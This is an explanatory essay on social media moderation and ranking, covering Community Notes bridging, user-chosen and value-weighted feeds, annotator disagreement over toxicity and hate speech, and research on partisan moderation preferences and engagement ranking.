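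The Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks at first, and to leave out repressive countries with weak civil societies until it could show that it protected contributors' privacy. In June, Meta committed in its *Community Notes PAO* to implementing "in part" the Board's guidance on choosing countries. Meta's list of test countries in September included Nicaragua and Venezuela, where governments have jailed their critics.

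### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

X's formula places each rater on a single axis, which assumes that one main disagreement divides people. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings and allowing more than one axis. They compared how well each version predicted ratings they had held back, partly using a later set of data. Adding a second axis cut the prediction error by 6%, while a third axis cut it by only 0.3%.

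They interpret the main axis as left against right and the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. This interpretation is based on the topics at either end and is less certain than the existence of a second axis. A conservative who trusts public health agencies and one who doesn't may be close together on X's line. If both approve a note about vaccines, they have bridged a real disagreement that the model can't represent.

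Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the trust axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the axis to the model would not by itself get the second group published, because their helpfulness scores are low with or without it. But it would show that people at one end of the axis support them. X would then have to decide what counts as opposing sides. Fewer notes would pass if it required agreement across both the political and trust divides, and more would pass if agreement across either were enough.

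The problem could be worse in countries where ethnicity, religion, language or caste matters more than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a somewhat reassuring study of 13 countries, in which X's axis matched the left-right divide. The Oversight Board is more worried about minorities. Suppose supporters of two rival parties each make up 45% of contributors and an ethnic minority makes up the other 10%. If both parties' supporters believe the same falsehood about the minority, a note repeating it could win approval from both sides, and the minority's ratings might be too few to stop it. The Board recommended extreme caution in countries whose violent divisions don't fit a single axis.

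Some communities have too few raters for the bridging formula to matter much. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos studied were in Greek script. These had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised that share to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. The formula therefore didn't seem to disadvantage Greek notes, but most Greek posts would never get a note. Bridging does not address such "biases due to omission", in the words of *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages.

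### Truths that one side rejects

Bridging measures whether opposing groups accept a statement, and people can reject a true one. Someone who distrusts health agencies may rate a vaccine note unhelpful because it cites one, no matter how good the evidence is. If enough people on one side do the same, the note stays hidden.

Requiring approval from both sides gives note writers a reason to use sources their opponents trust. Defenders can also point to the accuracy of published notes. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of published notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But X published only 9% of the notes on COVID and vaccines in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, and neither figure measures how many of the other 91% were accurate.

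A platform could combine notes with professional fact-checking, as the Oversight Board wants. In its comments to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested approving certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or giving their ratings more weight. Automatic approval would let accurate notes appear even when one side rejects them. But someone would have to certify the fact-checkers, and people who distrust professional fact-checking would distrust the certifier for the same reason.

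## The case for letting each user choose

X has to decide whether a community note appears for everyone, but two people can see different posts in their feeds on the same platform. Some researchers and designers therefore conclude that when people disagree about what a feed should favour, each person can pick the filter or ranking she prefers, and nobody has to settle the question for all of them.

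Facebook accepted the premise in 2015, when product manager Frantz told each user, in *Updated Controls for News Feed*, that "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you". Personal settings also suit some disagreements well. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable posts altogether, while others wanted to see the misinformation their relatives were reading so that they could talk to them about it. Demoting such posts for everyone serves only the first group.

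### What users can already change

Most platforms let people block accounts, mute words or hide sensitive material. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) points out that most such tools only remove items from what the platform has chosen. A writer for The Markup described pressing "Don't recommend channel" on one objectionable YouTube video after another, and wished instead for a menu of recommenders ranging from "hate-free" to "full-on hate".

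In 2022, Facebook added buttons for asking to see more or less of something, and it now labels them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The buttons supply far less data than likes and other interactions, which produce billions of examples (Meta, 2022). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe users who don't trust the buttons and instead like other posts, hoping to crowd out the ones they don't want. These likes give the model misleading labels.

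### Feeds made by other people

A more ambitious proposal is middleware, software from independent providers that selects or filters a platform's posts for a user. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives examples including a feed from a civil rights organisation, a fact-checking layer from a news outlet and a family-friendly version of an unfiltered feed. Supporters also argue that governments would find it harder to suppress speech if they had to pressure many providers instead of a few companies.

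Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has offered something close to this since 2023. A creator uses an outside tool such as SkyFeed or Graze to write a rule for a custom feed, usually a list of keywords or hashtags. The tool collects the matching posts, and any user can add the feed to her app. Some creators use lists of approved authors instead. One popular news feed includes only organisations its creator has vetted, and an art feed favours artists with few followers and bans AI-generated images.

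A feed creator's decisions apply only to their own feed. The creator of one academic feed told Zhou and colleagues that posts about Israel bombing hospitals stay in because they are medically relevant, although some people might take offence. Anyone who disagrees can use another feed or make their own. Another creator said that removing a contributor on Twitter had been permanent and heavy-handed, whereas on Bluesky a creator can take someone off a feed's list, discuss the problem and add them back.

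Zhou and colleagues interviewed 26 feed creators and tool developers and collected data on 88,302 feeds. Because Bluesky doesn't publish who uses a feed, they counted the people who had liked it. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

Running a feed also takes unpaid work. One developer, whose free tool hosts thousands of feeds, said that donations from about 150 supporters no longer covered the cost of the servers. Bluesky's own Discover feed also had the advantage of data on clicks and views that outsiders couldn't see, though Bluesky has begun to share such data with feed developers. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised "For You" feed became the most liked custom feed on the network. Many people who had a choice therefore picked something close to an ordinary platform's feed,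 though a defender of choice can reply that they at least chose it themselves.

### Telling the feed what to do

In October 2026 Facebook began letting people describe what they want to see in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can type a request to a chatbot or edit the list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their behaviour. The changes affect both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook may also ask what someone liked or disliked about a post after they press "Interested" or "Not interested". RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* reported that Instagram had given all its American users a simpler panel in December 2025, which let them add or remove topics for Reels.

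Meta still decides how much a user's request counts. According to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook gives an interest extra weight for a limited period after a user adds it. If she asks for local history but keeps watching cookery videos, her request may have little effect once that period ends.

Small studies suggest that starting a custom feed is easier than maintaining one. Participants in *Bonsai* (2025) built Bluesky feeds from plain-language descriptions, and one said they had an almost final product after five minutes. But six participants' first feeds didn't meet their expectations, and they either stopped using them or started again. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of feed controls. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and participants cared more about whether they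 could check and correct what a control had done.

### Ranking by declared values

Choosing topics is a poor way to express some preferences. Someone may want political posts that focus less on winning, or kinder posts about work. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system for such requests and presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

They began with a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, pleasure, wealth and equality. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The language model GPT-4o reads each post's text, images and links and scores every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the system sorts her posts by the sum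 of their weighted scores. X's engagement formula combines predicted actions in the same way, but the user doesn't set its weights.

Suppose one reader sets caring to 1 and success to −0.5, while another sets caring to 0.25 and success to 1:

| Post | Caring | Success | First reader's total | Second reader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse raises money for a patient's family | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
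| A graduate thanks her parents for her prize | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.75 |
| A founder celebrates record sales | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |

The first reader sees the nurse's post at the top, and the second sees it at the bottom.

On this scale, a post that mocks tradition gets the same 0 for tradition as a post about the weather. A reader who values tradition can use the tradition slider to raise posts that support it, but not to rank the mocking post below the one about the weather.

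### Could people tell the difference?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the system on posts from people's own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 Americans answered a questionnaire about their values. The system then ranked about 270 posts from each person's feed by one of that person's top values, and showed the first 20 beside the first 20 in X's order, without saying which was which. Participants picked the feed they thought had more content reflecting the value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied by value. It was 100% for power, though only four people judged that value, about 90% for caring, and 47% for "respect", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

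In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to identify the feed that used their settings. They succeeded in 63.4% of trials. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more. People would score about 63.4% overall if they recognised their feed in about 27% of trials and guessed in the rest. This suggests that they could sometimes see the sliders' effect in 20 posts, but often could not. The task did not test whether they would rather read the feed that used their settings.

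Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings tended to match the values they reported in the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39. The new order of posts had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. This fits the 2026 finding that X's feed tends to amplify posts that conflict with users' values. The rank correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random shuffle would also score near zero. People may also want things from a feed that aren't on Schwartz's list, such as news from friends.

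The system can only reorder posts that X has already selected. If X's model never selects a post about a neighbour's charity, no setting of the caring slider will bring it into the feed.

### Who decides what counts as caring?

A user who sets her own weights still relies on someone else's labels. For *Whose Values?* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to rate which of Schwartz's values appeared in 5,211 posts from X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expressed equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility, because some read it as a reminder not to be too sure about other people's lives.

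The researchers measured agreement by how similarly two raters ordered the 19 values for the same post:

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters' | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

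These figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most values score 0 on most posts, so if two people each see a different faint value in a post, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree about the other 17 values. Epstein and colleagues also left out cases where a rater saw no values, even if the other rater agreed. Comparing the rows is more informative. Plain GPT-4o matched people less well than people matched one another, even though the raters agreed so little despite training and a screening test.

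Some of the disagreement came from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether she saw it in a post. Two readers could therefore set the caring slider to the same point and expect different posts.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings from the same research. GPT-4o differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual person differed by 1.07. That makes it a reasonable judge of what people on average see in a post. But users who set their own weights with the slider still rely on GPT-4o's scores, and they may not see a post as the average person does. If the first reader in the example thought the graduate was boasting and scored her post 0 for caring, its total would fall from 0.5 to −2.5, level with the founder's.

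People could recognise a caring feed about 90% of the time, although caring was among the values on which raters differed most from the average. Both can be true because 20 posts can look caring as a group even if a reader would not call several of them caring.

Adjusting the model to each person helps it predict their ratings. Epstein and colleagues asked every participant the same 25 questions about example posts and used the answers to predict how that person would rate new ones. A newer model than GPT-4o might estimate the average rating better, but it would still need information about each individual to predict the ratings of people who disagree. The Markup's "hate-free" setting has the same problem, since somebody would have to define hate for it or learn each user's definition.

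### Most people don't choose

Critics object that few people will use these options, so whoever sets the default still decides for nearly everyone. Bluesky's figures support this objection. The custom feeds that Zhou and colleagues studied had about 1.3 million likes in total. Even if each like came from a different account, only about 4% of the 33 million accounts they found would have liked one. People can use a feed without liking it, and many accounts are probably dormant, but the figure is low for a network built around choice.

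Defenders can reply that people can't choose what they don't know about. Creators told Zhou and colleagues that new users don't know custom feeds exist, and that Bluesky's suggestions list had shown the same feeds for two years, all in English. A platform could ask people to choose when they join, and some laws already require a choice of feed. Choosing also takes less effort if a person can adopt a feed from someone she trusts instead of setting 19 sliders. But once there are 100,000 feeds, somebody has to decide which ones to recommend, and that decision becomes a new default.

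### Feeds that flatter their owners

People who choose their own feeds may hear only what they want to hear. In the CHI study, 93.6% of the people with all the sliders chose settings that correlated positively with their own values, so a critic could expect them to end up with posts from people like themselves. But people who share a value can still differ in their politics, and engagement ranking already gives people more of what they respond to. A user who wants to hear from her opponents could choose a feed that includes them, which is harder when the platform guesses her preferences from her clicks.

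People may also choose settings that reflect who they would like to be rather than what they want to see. X's ranking favoured pleasure and novelty most, while the participants' settings boosted selflessness more than personal success. The participants may have wanted more posts about other people's welfare, but the study lasted less than an hour, too short to show whether they would keep those settings after a month. Without that evidence, we can't tell which explanation is right.

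### The person a filter doesn't protect

Personal choice alone can't protect people who are attacked. Suppose someone spreads a false story that a teacher abuses children. The teacher can mute every post about it, but her neighbours and employer will still see the story, and muting may leave her less informed about who is threatening her. Her neighbours could choose filters that remove the story, but those most inclined to believe it are the least likely to do so.

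Custom feeds can add to the danger. A keyword feed collects posts without their authors' consent. One creator was pleased that his board-game feed picked up posts by people who had never heard of it, and that they found a community there. A hostile creator could use the same method to gather posts by members of a minority for an audience that wants to harass them.

Supporters of choice can accept common rules for such cases and leave everything else to users. They have reason to keep those rules narrow. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which moderators removed minority users' posts for repeating the racist language used against them. Most people would probably agree to ban publishing a stranger's home address, but they disagree about when an insult to a group becomes hate. A platform can't leave that decision to each reader's settings if the harm comes from what other readers see.

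## Are disputed labels mistakes or differences in values?

If an insult harms a group through what other people read, a platform needs one decision for everybody. Its annotators often disagree, and the right response depends on why. If some of them slipped or misunderstood the guideline, the platform can get closer to the right answer by writing clearer guidelines and paying more people to label each post. But if they want different rules, these remedies only hide the disagreement. Adding annotators gives a more precise estimate of which side is larger, and a detailed guideline makes everyone record the opinion of whoever wrote it.

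Companies often treat disagreement among raters as error. *When annotators disagree*, a paper on Amazon's research site, describes majority vote as a common industry method for reducing raters' mistakes. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, object that the standard measures of a model's performance work well only when each item has one correct answer.

### Asking the same person twice

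*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to separate slips from settled opinions. It defines a person's settled opinion as the label they would give most often if they judged the same comment repeatedly. If they label a comment twice and give different answers, at least one was a slip.

Jigsaw's public dataset of 1.8 million comments includes 100,696 of these repeated labels. Suppose an annotator departs from her settled opinion with probability p each time she answers. She contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers is a slip, so:

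share of contradictions = 2p(1 − p)

On comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.177.

Now take a comment that six out of ten annotators call toxic. Let t be the share of people whose settled opinion is "toxic". The "toxic" votes come from people who hold that opinion and report it, and from people who hold the opposite opinion and slip:

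0.6 = (t × 0.823) + ((1 − t) × 0.177)

This gives a t of about 0.65, so removing the slips turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35. About a third of people still disagree with the majority. If the rate of slips were the same but only one annotator in ten had dissented, the method would have treated the comment as unanimous, because slips alone could explain the dissent.

### How a score of 0.95 became 0.73

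The usual measure for a toxicity classifier is ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The best published model on Jigsaw's data scored 0.95, with the majority label counted as correct.

Gordon and colleagues instead counted each person's settled opinion as a correct answer. By this measure, a hypothetical classifier that reproduces every majority label scored only 0.73, and the score of a real model they trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

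A small example shows how a classifier can match every majority label and still disagree with many people. Suppose 100 people have settled opinions on two comments:

| | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 65 | 35 | toxic |
| Comment 2 | 20 | 80 | not toxic |

The classifier flags comment 1 and passes comment 2. Its labels match 65 of the 85 "toxic" opinions (76%) and 80 of the 115 "not toxic" opinions (70%). For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, ROC AUC is the average of these two shares, which here also happens to be 0.73.

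In Jigsaw's data, the imaginary classifier's errors were mostly on settled opinions that a comment was toxic. It matched only 49% of these opinions, because the majority outvoted the people who held the rest.

Slips explain only part of the drop. The imaginary classifier scored 0.70 without correction for slips, so removing them closed about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score. Another way of estimating slips, based on the labels of similar annotators, raised the score to 0.81 and closed just over a third of the gap. The same kind of classifier agreed with 91% of settled labels when sorting photographs into categories such as cats and cars, but with only 63% when judging whether articles were credible.

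These figures are estimates. Some annotators had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could check their correction against each person's most frequent answer. The correction closed only about a third of the gap in ROC AUC. A classifier that predicted the share of people who object would also score above 0.73, because it could rank a comment that 90% of people object to above one that 60% object to.

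A more basic difficulty is that a settled opinion can still be a mistake. Someone who misreads the guideline will probably misread it the same way next time, and someone who doesn't know what a word means will give the same wrong answer twice. To find such mistakes, researchers have to supply the missing information and see whether people change their labels.

### What annotators didn't know about dialect

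In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective on African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect do not regard the first sentence as toxic.

The researchers trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. Among tweets that the workers had not found offensive, it wrongly marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of White Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction with all five Twitter datasets they tested.

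Sap and colleagues then gave 1,351 tweets to new groups of annotators. Among annotators who saw only the text, 42.5% said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. Among those who were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to treat it as a clue to the author's race, 33.1% said so. Some of the original labels therefore came from missing information, and a better guideline could prevent them. The researchers acknowledge that annotators may also have avoided calling tweets offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced. Even with the extra information, about a third of the answers were still that the tweets could offend someone.

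Information is less likely to change labels that come from hostility. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. This is a difference in values, but a platform can recognise that and still refuse to let racist beliefs determine what stays up.

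The dialect problem persists in tools newer than those of 2019. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used model, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Larger and newer models can do better. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2026) compared AI models with 1,854 people and found that the more advanced models took context into account much as people did, though demographic biases remained.

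### Disagreement inside a community

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because their meaning depends on the speaker. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 annotators judged posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. The slurs are used against Black people, gay people and women, and there were 100 posts for each. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

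The annotators agreed little more than chance would predict. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When the annotators supposed that the author belonged to the group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for each slur. The highest alpha for any question was 0.33, for whether women found a use of the slur against women derogatory.

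Some of this disagreement probably came from missing context. One annotator took a tweet as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The annotators couldn't see the author's profile or the replies, which might have settled such cases. The researchers didn't ask anyone to label a post twice, so they couldn't rule out that slips lowered agreement too. But in interviews, annotators traced their different judgements to their upbringing and their own history with the word, which better instructions wouldn't change. The researchers recruited a small sample through networks for people who work in AI.

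The study also found unequal over-removal. For the slur against Black people, Perspective's score differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would report the post if its author were Black, but by only 0.14 if the author were not. The score doesn't depend on the author, so in effect every post was scored as if its author were not Black. The two gaps were almost equal for the slur against gay people (0.31 and 0.30), and for the slur against women the score was slightly closer to the judgements about authors who were women. The size of each gap is hard to interpret because the researchers treated Perspective's score as the probability that a post attacks someone's identity, whereas the annotators said whether they would report it as hate speech. The difference between 0.42 and 0.14 is more reliable because both comparisons use the same scores.

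### Who wants comments removed

A person can also agree that a comment is toxic and still want it to stay up. Chen and Lee separated these two judgements using answers from 16,221 American crowd workers about 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five people rated each comment from 0 to 4 for toxicity, then said whether the site should allow it, remove it or decide according to context. About 15% of the answers were "remove".

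Alpha for the removal decisions was only 0.14. Everyone gave the same answer about removal on 54% of the comments, but random answers with the same overall removal rate would have been unanimous on about 44%.

Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comment and adjusted for age, education and politics. The removal figures in the table cover only comments that people disagreed on. LGB stands for lesbian, gay and bisexual.

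| Group | Chance of asking for removal | Average toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 33% (men: 30%) | 0.03 points lower than men's |
| Asian respondents | 39% | 0.02 lower than White respondents' |
| Black respondents | 35% | 0.30 higher than White respondents' |
| Hispanic respondents | 33% | 0.08 higher than White respondents' |
| LGB respondents | 33% (others: 31%) | 0.28 higher than others' |

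All three racial minorities asked for removal more often than White respondents did. Women and Asian respondents wanted more removals although they found the comments no more toxic than others did. They disagreed about what a site should do with a toxic comment, and a clearer definition of "toxic" would not settle that. But Black and LGB respondents found the same comments more toxic.

### Simulating different moderators

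Chen and Lee then simulated what would happen if a site acted on these judgements. Each run draws 20 respondents as moderators. For each comment that at least one of them had rated, it picks one of those raters and removes the comment if that person had said "remove". It then compares each group's average toxicity rating for all the comments with its average for those that remain. If women's average falls from 1.0 to 0.8, women's "toxicity reduction" is 20%. Chen and Lee ran the simulation 2,000 times for each mix of moderators.

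Groups got a larger reduction when more of the moderators were like them. As the share of male moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. When the moderators matched Reddit's, three-quarters of whom are men, the reduction was larger for men than for women (15.0% against 12.1%). When they matched the US population, it was larger for women than for men (17.5% against 14.9%).

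Matching the moderators to the population did not help all users equally. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four realistic pools that Chen and Lee tried, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users got a reduction of 9.3–11.4%, compared with 14–18% for other users, and caught up only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the moderators. When a majority of five moderators decided each comment, the pool had to be about 70% LGB for LGB users to catch up, and about 60% Black for Black users to match White users.

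Chen and Lee attribute this to the group's small size. LGB people make up about 6% of the population in their benchmark, so in a representative pool they would make about one decision in seventeen. If other moderators don't see what is wrong with a comment, it usually stays up. Chen and Lee suggest jury learning as a way to give such groups a larger share of decisions than their share of the population.

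Their regression results suggest another reason. Among people who gave a comment the highest toxicity rating, Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to want it removed, and LGB respondents were less likely than others. So some of the toxic comments that remained for these groups were ones they would not have removed themselves.

The study's measure of protection may also widen the gap. Black and LGB respondents started from higher toxicity ratings, so the same improvement is a smaller percentage for them. A fall of 0.15 points is a 15% reduction from an average of 1.0 but only 11.5% from an average of 1.3. The group that started higher would still find the remaining comments more toxic.

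The advantage of having moderators like oneself may be overstated too. For about six in ten of the ratings by Black respondents, no other Black respondent had rated the same comment. When the simulation chose the only Black rater of a comment as its moderator, it used that person's own rating to measure the benefit to Black users. Part of the apparent agreement within the group therefore comes from comparing people's judgements with their own ratings. Chen and Lee also tested panels of up to 20 moderators, using a model to predict the votes of people who had not rated a comment. Black and LGB users still did worst, but the researchers had adjusted those predictions to fit the same ratings.

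The respondents were crowd workers giving personal opinions, and the dataset deliberately included many disputed comments. Real moderators usually apply a written rule alongside software and an appeals process, which could reduce how much decisions depend on who the moderators are. The study is good evidence that groups want different things removed, but weaker evidence about how well any actual platform protects them.

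### What Democrats and Republicans would remove

In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that Democrats and Republicans agree about hate speech more than each party expects of the other. In December 2023 they asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a social media platform and decide what to do about a series of posts. They randomly varied which group each post targeted, who wrote it and how severe it was, from criticism to incitement.

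Most decisions were to remove the posts, whichever group they targeted. The share removed was 60.4% for posts against Black people, 58.6% for posts against Jews, 54.8% for posts against Palestinians and 54.6% for posts against White people. Democrats and Republicans both prioritised removing posts against Black people and Jews over posts against White people. Both removed more posts as the language became more severe, and neither was harsher on authors from the other party. The main difference between the parties was that only Democrats prioritised removing posts against Palestinians over posts against White people.

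The parties differed more on how much to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act against a post, and almost 25 points more likely to remove dehumanising ones. In classifier terms, the two parties ranked the posts in much the same order but set different thresholds. A platform could therefore build one hate-speech score that suits both parties and still face an argument about the threshold.

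Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against Black people and overestimated how often they would remove posts against White people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against Jews and White people.

This agreement covers posts about four racial, ethnic or religious groups. Solomon and colleagues did not ask about women, LGBTQ people, Muslims or immigrants, so their results can't show whether the parties agree about the groups for which Meta loosened its rules in 2025. The participants also read descriptions that stated how severe the posts were, whereas annotators have to judge severity for themselves. People who agree that a site should remove dehumanising posts may disagree about whether a particular joke is dehumanising.

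The division over false news is wider. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false political headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans were more than twice as likely to call removal censorship (65% against 29%).

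Some people didn't believe the fact-checkers, and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But even among people who agreed that a headline was false, Appel and colleagues found that Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. People who accept a correction may differ in other ways from those who don't, but the gap was similar for the eight headlines that both parties found about equally inaccurate. Better fact-checking would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

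Party loyalty explained less of the disagreement. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that hurt their side and 64% of those that helped it, while Republicans treated both kinds alike. All the headlines attacked politicians, so these results may not apply to hate speech or false claims about health. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023) covers other subjects, including vaccines and Holocaust denial, and also found that the parties differed over removal among people who had the facts right.

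A gap in values can still change. Appel and colleagues cite a study from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech. They suggest that people may partly take their views on removal from their party's leaders. If so, a platform that set its threshold by today's gap might have to move it when those leaders change their message.

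## Does engagement show what people value?

Engagement data shows only that a user clicked, replied or kept watching, whereas researchers can ask an annotator why she called a post hateful. A platform that ranks by engagement can say it is serving users only if the posts they react to are also the ones they would want on reflection. If they often aren't, the platform can't defend its ranking by arguing that changing it would be paternalistic, because users themselves would want different posts on reflection.

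In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. But engagement alone can't show whether it is a good measure of what people value, so researchers have compared it with people's opinions of individual posts, their declared values and their mental health.

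### Asking people about each tweet

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, described the emotions in each one, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set already reflects whom people chose to follow, so the comparison shows what Twitter's ranking added to that choice.

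The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
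| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, if ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would express more anger than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Users would prefer a random political tweet from the engagement feed to one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, which somewhat supports ranking by behaviour. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed, and among political tweets the gap in expressed anger grew to 0.75. The case against engagement ranking is therefore much stronger for political tweets than for other tweets.

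The audit captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also had to judge every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. The comparison may understate the effect of ranking, because people find some of the accounts they follow through an algorithm.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent. The ten tweets with the most points made up her "stated preference" feed, with ties broken at random.

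This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

How the feed breaks ties matters a great deal. Suppose a reader says yes to 14 of 20 tweets, and four of those 14 are attacks by her own side on its opponents. If ties are broken at random, about three of the ten tweets in her feed will be such attacks. If the platform favours tweets without hostility, the other ten fill the feed and she sees no attacks, while still getting only tweets she asked for. Milli and colleagues tried a version of this rule, and it greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their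 own side. But it also brought back a judgement that did not come from the user, namely that hostility should break the tie.

People may prefer their own side deliberately. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may regret favouring their own race in a feed but still endorse favouring their own party. Another possible explanation is that the pool of tweets was small and engagement ranking had selected about half of it. Readers might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool contained more such posts.

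### Comparing the ranking with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares posts with people's declared values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, who completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 basic values and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. A language model trained on human ratings scored the posts for the same values. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that X would promote a post from an account the person followed.

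X's ranking gave the largest boosts to posts expressing obedience to rules, the security of society, and tradition. It demoted posts expressing caring, dependability, concern for all people and the protection of nature. To see how well this pattern suited each person, the researchers used a rank correlation, which falls to −1 when one ordering reverses the other. This example uses five of the study's amplification figures and two invented readers:

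| Value | Amplification by X | First reader's ranking | Second reader's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of society | 0.021 | 4th | 2nd |
| Tradition | 0.017 | 5th | 1st |
| Protecting nature | −0.003 | 2nd | 5th |
| Dependability | −0.009 | 3rd | 4th |
| Caring | −0.012 | 1st | 3rd |
| Rank correlation with X's order | | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The same ranking works against the first reader's values and moderately suits the second's.

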